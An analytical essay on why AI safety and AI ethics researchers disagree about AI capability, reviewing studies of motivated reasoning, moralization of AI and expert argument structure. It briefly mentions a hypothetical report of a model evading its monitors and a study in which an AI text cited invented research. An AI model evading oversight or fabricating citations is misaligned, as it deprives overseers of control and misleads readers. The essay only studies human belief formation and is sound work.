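Several explanations for a lasting disagreement about AI capability are consistent with these calculations. People may start from different priors because they use different comparisons, and they don't need a political reason to prefer one comparison over another. Someone who expects AI to follow the pattern of electricity and the internet will start with a low probability of rapid upheaval, while someone who extrapolates the growth in computing power will start with a higher one.

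People may also trust different sources. An ethics researcher might rely on university studies of deployed systems, while a safety researcher relies on tests of the newest models. This difference is hard to tell apart from motivated belief because, as Druckman and McGrath note, people tend to find a source credible when they already agree with it. They cite a study in which people who were certain that global warming was happening later turned less often to conservative media, which tends to be sceptical of it. Those people may have been looking for comfort, or avoiding outlets they thought were wrong.

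Sorting can also lead people with different forecasts to end up in different places. In the Transformer essay on the left and AI, for example, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described optimistic researchers moving to industry. Imagine that half of researchers are optimistic about progress and half are sceptical. If 70% of the optimists and 30% of the sceptics go into industry, and the rest into academia, industry will be 70% optimistic and academia 70% sceptical, although nobody has changed their mind.

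A journalist who calls only professors will hear mostly doubt, and one who calls only companies will hear mostly excitement, so each could honestly report a consensus. Dan Kagan-Kans, who wrote the essay, thinks the separation has probably also made industry too optimistic and academia too sceptical, because the two groups no longer have to work alongside each other. This second effect would change the researchers' own beliefs, which sorting alone doesn't do.

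Sorting also complicates the accusation that people believe what their employers want. If an engineer joined an AI company because she already expected rapid progress, her salary, shares and optimistic colleagues can't explain why she formed that forecast, though they could explain why she keeps it. The same is true of an academic who went into AI ethics because she already thought AI systems were overrated. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave no figures, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement sorting explains. It can hardly explain all of it, because safety and ethics researchers work in both industry and academia.

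### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each explanation leads to different expectations about what people will do next.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Different priors | Forecasts converge once there is enough evidence that both sides accept |
| Different trusted sources | A forecast moves when a source the person trusts confirms the result |
| Sorting | People held their forecast before they took the job |
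| Motive | People are stricter with unwelcome results than with welcome ones that are equally surprising and equally well supported |

A person's belief may come from both motivated reasoning and a different starting assumption, so these tests are better for estimating how much each contributes than for choosing between them.

Forecasts recorded in advance are useful because people tend to remember their past predictions as better than they were. Someone who says in 2026 that they always expected AI to write good software may be right, but only a dated prediction shows it. Conditional predictions are even more useful. Clara could write down that if AI-written research papers pass expert review by the end of 2027, she will raise her forecast from 10% to 31%. If the papers pass and she goes only to 14%, she has given the evidence less weight than she said she would. She may have a good excuse,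 such as careless reviewers. But a long series of such excuses, all favoring the same conclusion, would be hard to explain without a motive.

Conditional predictions also expose a bias in the other direction. Suppose the probability of a pass is 80% if transformative AI is near and 20% if it isn't. A failure is then four times as probable if transformative AI isn't near. A safety researcher who would raise their probability that it is near from 10% to 31% after a pass must therefore lower it to about 3% after a failure. Three passes and three failures should leave the researcher at 10%. One who counts every pass but explains away every failure will end up at 88% and believe the evidence was overwhelming.

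Scrutinising unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones isn't enough to show bias, because unwelcome results are often surprising too, and there are good reasons to check a surprising result twice. A fair test compares results that are equally surprising but not equally welcome. The safety camp is unusually useful for separating surprise from unwelcomeness, because many of its members expect what they dread. Evidence that progress has stalled would be surprising but welcome to them, at least as far as their own survival is concerned. If they attack such evidence harder than evidence of a breakthrough, their priors might explain it, or a wish to have been right all along, but hope would not.

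The economist Michael Thaler found a way to remove priors from the comparison. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), participants first estimated the answer to a factual question by giving a median, a number they thought the correct answer was equally likely to be above or below. A source that might be truthful or fake then said that the correct answer was higher or lower than their estimate. By a participant's own estimate, a truthful source was equally likely to say either, so the message was no evidence about whether the source was truthful and should not have changed the participant's trust in it. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, report that Thaler's participants nevertheless tended to trust the messages that moved them in the direction they wanted.

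The same design would work for the dispute about AI. Researchers from both camps could give their median estimate of, say, the length of software task that the best model completes reliably. They would then hear that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate and rate how much they trusted that message. If ethics researchers trusted the "lower" message more and safety researchers trusted the "higher" message more, their different priors couldn't be the cause.

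In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues instead calculated what each participant ought to believe. About 1,500 Americans across two studies rated the probability that 16 political statements were true and, after each one, saw the word TRUE or FALSE. In the first study, this signal was correct two thirds of the time. In the second, participants judged how reliable the signals were. If Jane gives a statement a 70% chance and then sees TRUE, she should go to about 90% if she thinks the signals are 80% accurate, but only to 74% if she thinks they are 55% accurate. Her prior and her distrust of the signals can't explain a different answer. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking came closer to the correct answers overall, and there was little sign that they were more politically biased.

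These designs require evidence whose accuracy is known, and the accuracy of evidence about AI rarely is. Little and Nunnari therefore relied on the fact that order makes no difference to correct updating. Multiplying odds by 4 and then by 1.5 gives the same result as multiplying by 1.5 and then by 4. So if people who learn which side they are on before reading the evidence end up with different beliefs from people who learn it afterwards, something besides the evidence has affected them.

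In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, participants read about real American ballot proposals and learned which party's members supported them, either before or after reading reasons for or against. Party endorsements had a large effect on their opinions, more than twice that of a favourable reason, but the order made no difference. Participants seem to have treated an endorsement from their own party as information. In the second, participants had to argue for or against a proposal. Those arguing for it were about 7% more likely to favour it in a vote than those arguing against it, even when they learned their side only after reading the evidence. When they knew their side beforehand, the difference grew to nearly 12%.

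Little and Nunnari suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that activists, politicians and others who spend their time arguing may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If this holds for AI, the concern is greatest for the spokespeople of both camps, who were already committed to a side when they read almost every new result. Participants in the experiment defended positions that a computer had assigned to them minutes earlier, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in someone who has defended the same position for ten years.

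A rougher version of this test is to check whether a person's commitments or their forecast of AI capability changed first. If someone joins a campaign against AI companies in March and lowers their forecast in June, the commitment may have influenced the forecast. If the forecast fell first, joining can't have caused the drop. But people often sympathise with a cause long before they join it, and a single event, such as losing a job to a chatbot, could change both their politics and their view of AI. The dates therefore aren't enough without conditional predictions or evidence of unequal scrutiny.

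### What a proven motive would show

Even if the tests showed beyond doubt that Clara counts evidence at 1.5 because she dislikes AI companies, transformative AI might still be far away. Her wishes don't affect how fast AI progresses, and her arguments may be good ones, because a motivated reasoner has to find a presentable case. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and both camps commit it when they treat an opponent's motive as a refutation.

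Motives matter more when someone asks others to take a claim on trust. If Clara would have predicted slow progress whatever the evidence, her prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind. But others can check a test she publishes without knowing anything about her. Philosophers have studied the first kind of case under the name of debunking. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks how often a person can reasonably keep a belief by attributing bias to those who disagree. Doing so is harder to justify when opponents can make the same attribution just as easily.

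A harder problem is what Clara should do if she discovers her own motive. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realised that philosophers of his generation from Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those from Harvard mostly rejected it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted it, apparently because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it sound. Many AI researchers could tell a similar story. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2035 might have doubted it if she had had a different supervisor.

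Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a person's belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. Nearly every belief has some influence like this, so if they were all damaging, nobody could reasonably believe much. Learning about an influence matters when it gives a person evidence that they have made a mistake. Vavova attributes to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the view that only the reasons matter, so if Cohen's reasons are good, he can count himself lucky that Oxford introduced him to them. Vavova replies that this view would also let people ignore the news that a hypnotist had made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine.

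Her answer fits the cases in the dispute about AI. An engineer may expect rapid progress because she works at a leading laboratory, where she sees unreleased models. Her workplace has affected her belief by giving her information, which is no reason to doubt it. If she expects rapid progress because colleagues mock anyone who doubts it, she has reason to suspect an error and should look at the evidence again. She may well be influenced by both. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives a simple example of a cause that is also a reason. He believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen.

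Philosophers disagree about how much an irrelevant influence shows beyond that. According to Vavova, White holds that such influences are troubling only because they draw attention to something else, such as disagreement among intelligent people. Vavova thinks they pose a problem of their own. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that when a theist learns that her faith is due to her upbringing, this information alone can make her belief less justified. None of these positions allows an opponent to infer "you are wrong" from "you had a motive". At most, the person should become less confident, and by how much depends on how likely the motive was to mislead them.

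Vavova also discusses permissivism, the view that a body of evidence sometimes allows more than one rational conclusion. Anna might value forecasts that extend a measured trend, while Ben values explanations of how a change would come about, and both standards could be reasonable. If so, some disagreement about AI would be permanent and blameless. But people can still be faulted for breaking their own standards, as Ben would be if he demanded an explanation for every forecast except the ones he likes.

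### When values may set the standard of evidence

Values can also affect what a person does about AI without distorting what they believe. In a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist must therefore decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

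Suppose Anna and a colleague both put the probability of transformative AI within ten years at 31%, and a government asks them whether to start licensing large models now. Anna thinks being unprepared would be nine times as bad as licensing needlessly, so she should say yes at any probability above 10%. Her colleague thinks licences would entrench the biggest companies and that licensing needlessly would be four times as bad as being unprepared, so he should say no at any probability below 80%. They give opposite advice from the same forecast without either of them being biased.

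Readers can misunderstand both of them when they leave out the number. If the colleague tells a journalist that transformative AI "isn't close enough to legislate for", readers may take this as a low forecast, when he only has a high threshold for legislation. They could just as easily take Anna's warning as a high forecast. Some of the apparent disagreement about capability may therefore be a disagreement about which mistake is worse. In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that scientists report probabilities and leave others to decide what to accept. Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability is itself a judgement that the evidence is good enough, but readers are still much less likely to misread "31%" than "not close".

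The philosopher Heather Douglas has since distinguished proper from improper uses of values more exactly. In her account, values may help decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, but they may not be a reason to believe something is true. Anna's fear of catastrophe can justify acting at 31% but not raising that figure to 60%, and her colleague's dislike of large companies can't justify lowering it to 14%.

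Douglas also showed that such decisions come up long before anyone gives advice. In studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer, pathologists sometimes disagreed about whether a slide of rat liver showed a tumour. Counting doubtful slides as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm, and leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger. Reviewers who judge whether an AI-written paper is good enough to publish face the same choice with every borderline paper. If they disclose how they treated those papers, readers with different worries can count them the other way and see whether the result changes.

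## What experiments show about values shaping beliefs, including beliefs about AI

Douglas's rule allows people to use their values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not to judge how likely a claim is to be true. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people break this rule. Most of their experiments concern climate change, crime or guns, though some recent ones are about AI, and nearly all the participants were ordinary members of the public. There is also some evidence of the reverse effect, that changing people's beliefs about AI changes what they want done about it.

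### Disliking the remedy

People may deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea in four studies. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, then evaluated either a regulatory policy, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market one, such as green technology. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), only 22% of Republicans who had read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise that much, compared with 55% of those who had read about the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

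Liberals did something similar with crime. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

A carbon tax has no bearing on how much the planet will warm, so the Republicans' answers look motivated. But some may have inferred from the policy that a Democrat wrote the text, and discounted it for that reason. The experiments were also small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If 40 Republicans read each version, the 33-point gap has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

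Both camps in the AI dispute propose remedies that some people dislike. A person who fears corporate power may dislike licensing powerful models, because licences tend to favour the largest companies, and so may come to doubt that the models are dangerous. An investor who dislikes audits and lawsuits may come to doubt that hiring software discriminates.

### Moral judgement and group loyalty

Moral judgements can change people's beliefs about an act's harms and benefits. In *What Dilemma?* (2013), the psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto asked people about artificial dilemmas, such as killing one person to save several, and about real controversies, such as capital punishment. The more inherently wrong people thought an act was, the less benefit and more harm they expected from it. This could be because people condemn what they think is harmful, so Liu and Ditto also gave participants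 essays arguing that capital punishment was inherently moral or immoral, with no information about its effects. The essays still changed participants' beliefs about its harms and benefits.

By the same process, someone persuaded that image generators are built on theft might start to underrate their pictures, and someone persuaded that humanity has a duty to build superintelligence might start to think it is safer than it is.

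The legal scholar Dan Kahan emphasises loyalty to a group. One person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose them their friends, so they may be better off believing what their group believes. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results that was easy to misread. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream can seem to help because 223 is the largest number.

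People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice this. When the same figures were presented as crime data from cities with and without a ban on concealed handguns, numerate people did much better if the correct answer suited their politics, and the most numerate participants were the most divided. If this held for AI, the cleverest people in each camp would be the best at explaining away unwelcome results. But replications have had mixed results. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. The idea that intelligence makes bias worse is therefore a poor basis for accusing experts of bias.

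### Whether one side is more rigid

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, so that none of them can choose a method that favours their own theory. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, both are equally rigid, or people at the extremes are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change a belief after reading evidence.

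Their two studies had 6,181 American participants in total. People rated the accuracy of political statements, such as that the economy performs better under Democratic presidents, from 0 to 100. They then read that university research supported the statement, and rated it again. Each statement had a counterpart that favoured the other side. For every topic, more than half of the participants moved towards the evidence. Liberals moved by an average of 20.4 points and conservatives by 17.7 in the first study, and by 14.7 and 12.8 in the second. People with more extreme politics moved a little less, but by at most 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremity.

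Bowes and colleagues conclude that such small differences don't justify broad claims about ideology and rigidity. A participant who barely changed their mind after reading one sentence about research at the University of Alabama may have been sensibly cautious rather than rigid. In the AI dispute, the study is a reason to distrust claims that someone is closed to evidence about AI because they are a socialist, or because they are a libertarian who works in technology.

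### Moral objections to AI

Moralization is the process by which a preference turns into a matter of right and wrong. Someone who avoids a chatbot because it makes mistakes should start using it once it stops making them, but someone who thinks using it is wrong may not care how accurate it becomes. The psychologists Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues measured moralization in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that has gone through several versions.

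They first compared the moral language in news headlines about AI and other technologies, and found that headlines moralized AI roughly as much as vaccines and genetically modified food. The analysis covered 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024, according to Inzlicht's summary, reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution as *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. Moralization of AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

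The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents showed consequence insensitivity, meaning they would still object if the use proved safe and beneficial. Most also thought that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it would be wrong everywhere. Since "most" means more than half, between 22% and 44% of respondents would object to the least popular use regardless of its benefits, and between 3% and 6% would object to the most popular use on the same terms.

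These attitudes also predicted behaviour. The researchers invited participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI would have helped them. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. The long delay makes it unlikely that they were just trying to be consistent with their earlier answers.

People who condemned one use of AI, such as AI art, were also more likely to condemn others, such as AI companions and legal tools, and a single underlying factor best explained this pattern. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* took this as support for the idea that moral attitudes "emerge first" and shape later rationalizations about AI's effects. The later version, which has four studies, makes the more cautious claim that resistance to AI is "partly moral in nature".

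The caution is justified, because a single factor doesn't reveal which came first. A person might condemn all these uses for one reason, such as the belief that companies trained the systems on work they hadn't paid for. That belief could have come from a newspaper article or from a careful reading of copyright law. In the early version, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for the fourth use, which seems to have been chatbots. Opposition to chatbots, the product the two camps argue about most, may therefore be more open to evidence than opposition to AI art or AI companions.

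People can also refuse to use AI without thinking it is weak. Someone who would still object to AI if it were proven beneficial has no need to believe it is useless. They could admit that a model writes excellent poems and still think nobody should read them. The finding therefore supports the view that priorities don't depend on beliefs about capability at least as well as it supports the view that commitments shape those beliefs.

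### Objections that no benefit can answer

An objection can be insensitive to consequences and still be well reasoned. If a singer objects to software that copies her voice without permission, the fact that listeners love the copy doesn't refute her objection. Many people would refuse to buy clothes made with forced labour, however cheap and well made they were. In rule-based ethics, some acts are wrong because they violate a right or a duty, even if the results are good.

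The safety camp has objections like this too. Someone who thinks that no company has the right to risk everyone's lives won't be satisfied if the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 1%. Whether or not they are right, they aren't misreading the evidence.

There is more reason to suspect rationalization when people defend a moral objection with practical claims and keep the objection after those claims fail. Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht and colleagues found that people who moralized their opposition to AI typically justified it in practical language. Inzlicht draws a strong conclusion in his summary, writing that "you're watching someone feel" when they offer three reasons against AI and each fails under mild scrutiny.

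That will sometimes be true, but people who have to justify themselves to a stranger often choose reasons they expect the stranger to accept, and "it makes mistakes" is easier to defend than a theory of human dignity. Respondents may also have rejected the question's premise. Someone who distrusts the companies may have been asked to imagine that AI had been proved safe, wondered who had proved it, and answered that their view wouldn't change. This person would look insensitive to consequences in the survey, although they only doubted that the benefits would be real.

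In his introduction to *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), Inzlicht called AI "normal technology" and complained that otherwise smart people lose their minds when someone praises it. In August he introduced a second essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, in which Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that a rule-based objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is. Inzlicht also reminded readers that the moralizers, though loud, are a minority.

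His opinions don't invalidate the data, but they are a reason to also ask enthusiasts whether they would keep supporting a use of AI they love after it proved harmful. If most would, insensitivity to consequences would be common among people with strong opinions about AI, not just its opponents.

### Denying that AI is competent

The most direct evidence that a motive can lower people's opinion of AI's abilities comes from *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a project of ten studies presented as a poster at a psychology convention. Wang found that zero-sum beliefs, in which any gain for AI is a loss for humans, make AI seem more of a threat to human identity, and that people defend themselves by denying that AI is competent and refusing to identify with it.

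The effect was stronger when AI was superior to people and when the task was one that humans and AI share, and weaker when the task was dangerous. We would expect this if people are protecting their self-image. Someone might be proud of being able to write or comfort a friend, and hate to hear that a machine does it better, but few people would feel diminished by a machine that clears landmines. General ignorance of AI wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

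If the result holds up, progress in AI could make some people deny its abilities more firmly. If forecasts set priorities, their denial should gradually weaken instead. However, a poster gives other researchers little to check, and the studies concern willingness to adopt AI, so they don't show whether the same people expect slower progress over the next ten years. A zero-sum belief can also be accurate. For example, an illustrator whose clients have switched to an image generator has lost roughly what the generator's makers and users gained.

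Politics can affect how much people trust a particular AI system. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 804 participants. People read about a reliable AI system that had detected something unusual in an official's decisions. In one story, a bank's loan manager had been rejecting an abnormal number of same-sex couples. In another, a judge had been ruling against polluting companies more often than average. Participants rated how much they trusted the AI's judgement, whether the AI was being fair and whether someone should investigate the official.

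Participants' ratings depended partly on whether the verdict suited their politics, even after Liu and Moore controlled for participants' general attitude to AI. So the same person may call a system trustworthy or unreliable depending on whose wrongdoing it exposes. Prior beliefs could explain some of this, as with Kahan's quiz.

People's general opinion of AI may also affect how they judge its work. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate the reasoning in two texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI, without telling them which was which. On average, participants rated the human text higher. Those who preferred it tended to say that AI is weak at logic, while those who preferred the AI text tended to praise AI's logical structure.

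Cun and colleagues conclude that preconceptions influenced the ratings. But about nine in ten participants worked out which text came from the AI, and they gave their opinion of AI writing after reading it, so a disappointing text could just as easily have lowered their opinion of AI. Some participants praised the AI text for citing relevant research, but the AI had invented the citations.

Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test* found a related bias. Participants read justifications for various choices, some written by people and some by language models, and guessed who had written each one. They guessed correctly less than 75% of the time, so the effect of the real author can be separated from the effect of the supposed one. Participants did not prefer the human justifications overall, but they agreed less with justifications they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was.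 They may have agreed less because they thought an AI was the author, or they may have guessed that an AI was the author because they disagreed.

Together, these studies make it plausible that dislike of AI lowers people's opinion of particular outputs. None of them measured whether this dislike changes people's forecasts, which are what the two camps argue about.

### Party politics and jobs

Beliefs about AI's economic effects already differ by party. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in Public Opinion Quarterly in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. They asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used a statistical method to sort respondents into four groups according to their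 beliefs.

People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, such as restricting what companies can automate. Optimists preferred to help workers adapt through education, retraining or financial support. These beliefs also correlated with political preferences.

This result fits all three views about the order of beliefs and priorities. Voters may have worked out what AI will do and chosen a policy to match. They may have applied their party's account of companies and workers to AI, as Dolan thinks. Or they may always have wanted strict rules for employers, whatever the technology. A survey at one moment can't show which explanation is right or whether the parties are moving apart. It would help to ask the same people again after their party had changed its line on AI. If their beliefs about jobs changed along with the party's line, they probably took those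 beliefs from the party.

### When a changed belief changes what people want

If capability beliefs drive attitudes, people's attitudes should change when they imagine a more capable AI. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a test of this by Simon Friis and James Riley with 2,357 American adults. Each participant rated some of 940 occupations twice, first considering current AI and then an AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. Participants supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better AI.

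This is good evidence that beliefs about capability matter to the public. Friis and Riley also suggest that most resistance depends on perceived capability, but the two percentages don't establish that. With current AI, 70% of occupations lacked support. Better performance reduced that to 42%, which removed only 40% of the resistance. Friis and Riley found that people considered only a small group of occupations, such as clergy, childcare workers and therapists, off-limits on principle. People therefore remained opposed in many other jobs without a strong moral objection. They may have been thinking about wages and unemployment, which a better and cheaper AI would make worse.

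These results can be consistent with the finding that most opponents of AI would ignore proof of its benefits. The moralization surveys put that question only to people who already opposed a use of AI outright, while Friis and Riley averaged over all participants, including those with mild doubts. The average can shift a great deal even if a minority refuses to change its mind. The measured shift may also be inflated, because participants who rated the same job twice in a row could guess that the researchers expected a different answer the second time.

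Higher capability made these people more willing to accept the use of AI, but the safety camp treats it as a reason to oppose its use. The effect of believing AI is more capable evidently depends on whether people are thinking about an AI bookkeeper or a system that nobody can switch off.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closer to the safety camp's own argument. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a short talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the danger of extinction from AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Audience members answered the same questions before and after the event, and 89 people completed both surveys.

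| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

Risk estimates and priorities both rose after the talk, as expected if beliefs drive priorities, but the evidence is weak. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk on an alarming subject, and some people may have given higher answers to be polite. Kestin and Soares report the two increases separately, so it isn't clear whether the people who became more worried were the ones who gave the problem a higher priority. The talk could also have raised both by affecting people emotionally. The survey asked about risk, so participants could have raised their estimates because they had come to think AI is harder to control, with no change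 in how capable they expected it to be.

The participants' answers before the talk may be more informative than how they changed afterward. Before it, 93% already called the risk a global priority, but 43% put the probability of catastrophe below 40%, so at least 36% did both. These people called the risk a priority without thinking catastrophe was the most likely outcome, and a moderate drop in their forecast would probably not have changed that.

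Beliefs about AI's capability don't always explain people's attitudes toward it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in cross-country data and six further studies that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. Differences in how capable or ethical they thought AI was didn't account for this, and neither did fear of its effects on humanity. People who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical. This counts against the view that critics would change their minds if they understood the technology, because some enthusiasm depends on not understanding it.

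### From the public to experts

Almost none of these participants worked on AI, so applying the results to AI researchers takes some guesswork. Ten people in the Harvard audience described themselves as experts. Two of them lowered their estimate of the risk and eight didn't change it, while nine of the fifteen people who knew only a little about the subject raised theirs. The experts may have been stubborn, but they had presumably heard the arguments before and may have already taken them into account.

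Expertise could reduce bias by giving people better standards. Cun and colleagues taught some participants about logical reasoning before they rated the two texts. In this group, the gap between the ratings of the human text and the AI text was half as large (0.32 points compared with 0.64), and participants' reasons focused more on the arguments and less on their personal feelings. AI researchers have far more training than these participants received, so they should make crude misjudgements about what current systems can do less often than the public does.

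Forecasts leave more room for bias than judgments of current models do. Kunda argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a respectable case for it. It is hard to do that for the claim that a model failed a test it has passed, but an expert can argue well for almost any date between 2030 and 2100 for human-level AI. Survey participants also lose very little by changing their minds about AI, while a professor may lose grants, collaborators and the purpose of twenty years' work. Studies of the public could therefore overstate how badly experts misjudge today's models and understate how much experts' commitments affect their forecasts.

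Researchers could use Campbell and Kay's method to find out. Participants from both camps would read the same report of a model that had evaded its monitors. Half would then read a proposal to license only the largest companies, and half a proposal to put those companies' data centres under public control. Everyone would then estimate the chance that people will lose control of AI. If ethics researchers gave higher estimates after reading about public control than after reading about licensing, their doubts would come partly from disliking licensing, the usual remedy. A similar test could give safety researchers a report of biased hiring software, then a plan to pay for audits with either new money or money taken from research on catastrophic risk. If they judged the software less biased when the plan threatened their budget, they too would be letting their dislike of a remedy affect their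 view of the problem.

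## What the two sides disagree about when their reasoning is examined

Experts on AI risk have explained their reasoning in interviews, debates and surveys, and several researchers have looked for where it diverges. If worried and unworried experts want the same things but expect different events, their forecasts may be driving their priorities, but if they expect the same events and still disagree, something other than their forecasts must explain the disagreement.

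### Arguments on a podcast

The Lex Fridman Podcast is a series of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and technology executives. For *Why They Disagree*, which they revised in September 2026, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong analysed nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. They had language models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then break the summaries into conclusions and the premises that supported them. This produced 1,943 conclusions. The premises were of five kinds:

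- factual, about what is or was the case;
- forecast, about what will happen;
- causal, about what leads to what;
- evaluative, about what is good or bad;
- definitional, about what a word covers.

The models also filled in premises that guests had left out, assuming the guests meant to be coherent. Guests left at least one premise unstated for 76% of their conclusions. They stated 91% of their factual premises but only 57% of their evaluative ones.

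To study existential risk, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. They used models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions. In the 82% of pairs where one person couldn't, they used the models to look for contradictory premises. They counted a contradiction as a root disagreement if it didn't depend on any other.

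One pair was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades, while Yampolskiy compared permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven contradictions between their positions, which stemmed from only three underlying disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people's past success with countermeasures is any guide when one failure could be final.

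The table compares how often speakers used each kind of premise with how often they disagreed about it. The second topic is AI companions, chatbots that serve as friends or partners. Definitional premises make up the rest.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | AI companions: share of premises | AI companions: share of disagreements |
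|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 24.0% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 25.6% | 33.4% |

When guests discussed existential risk, they used factual premises more than any other kind, but two thirds of their root disagreements were about causes or forecasts. Disputes about jobs looked similar, and nearly half of the root disagreements there were about forecasts.

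Values mattered more in the argument about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that such systems can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner is as valuable as human company, and no measurement of loneliness could settle that. The high share of disagreements about values on this topic could be due to chance, because the comparison used only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Still, it suggests that the method can find such disagreements when they exist.

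Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They didn't check the later step, in which the models compared arguments and sorted the contradictions, and the percentages in the table depend on that step.

### How a dispute about priorities drops out

Values may also appear to matter little in disagreements about existential risk because of the question being debated. Hardly anyone thinks it would be acceptable for AI to kill everyone, so people argue about how likely it is. The two camps' values are more likely to clash over how to weigh a small chance of extinction against certain harm to people alive now.

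The comparison mostly leaves that clash out, because the models counted two conclusions as a disagreement only if nobody could hold both, and ignored differences of emphasis. For example, someone can believe both that hiring software discriminates and that AI may escape human control, so those two conclusions didn't count as a disagreement.

In one pair, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that talk of aligning superhuman AI distracts from immediate problems such as lost jobs, which is also the ethics camp's complaint. The economist Paul Krugman said that automation today is no different in kind from earlier shifts. The models marked the two conclusions as incompatible but then found no contradiction between the premises, so the pair added nothing to the count. Krugman was discussing how fast jobs disappear, while Ng was discussing which problems deserve attention.

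The labels also make the ethics camp hard to identify. The roboticist Sergey Levine said that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from overly capable systems. The models classified this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability. An ethics researcher who made the same point would therefore be classified as an optimist in the debate on extinction, along with Marc Andreessen.

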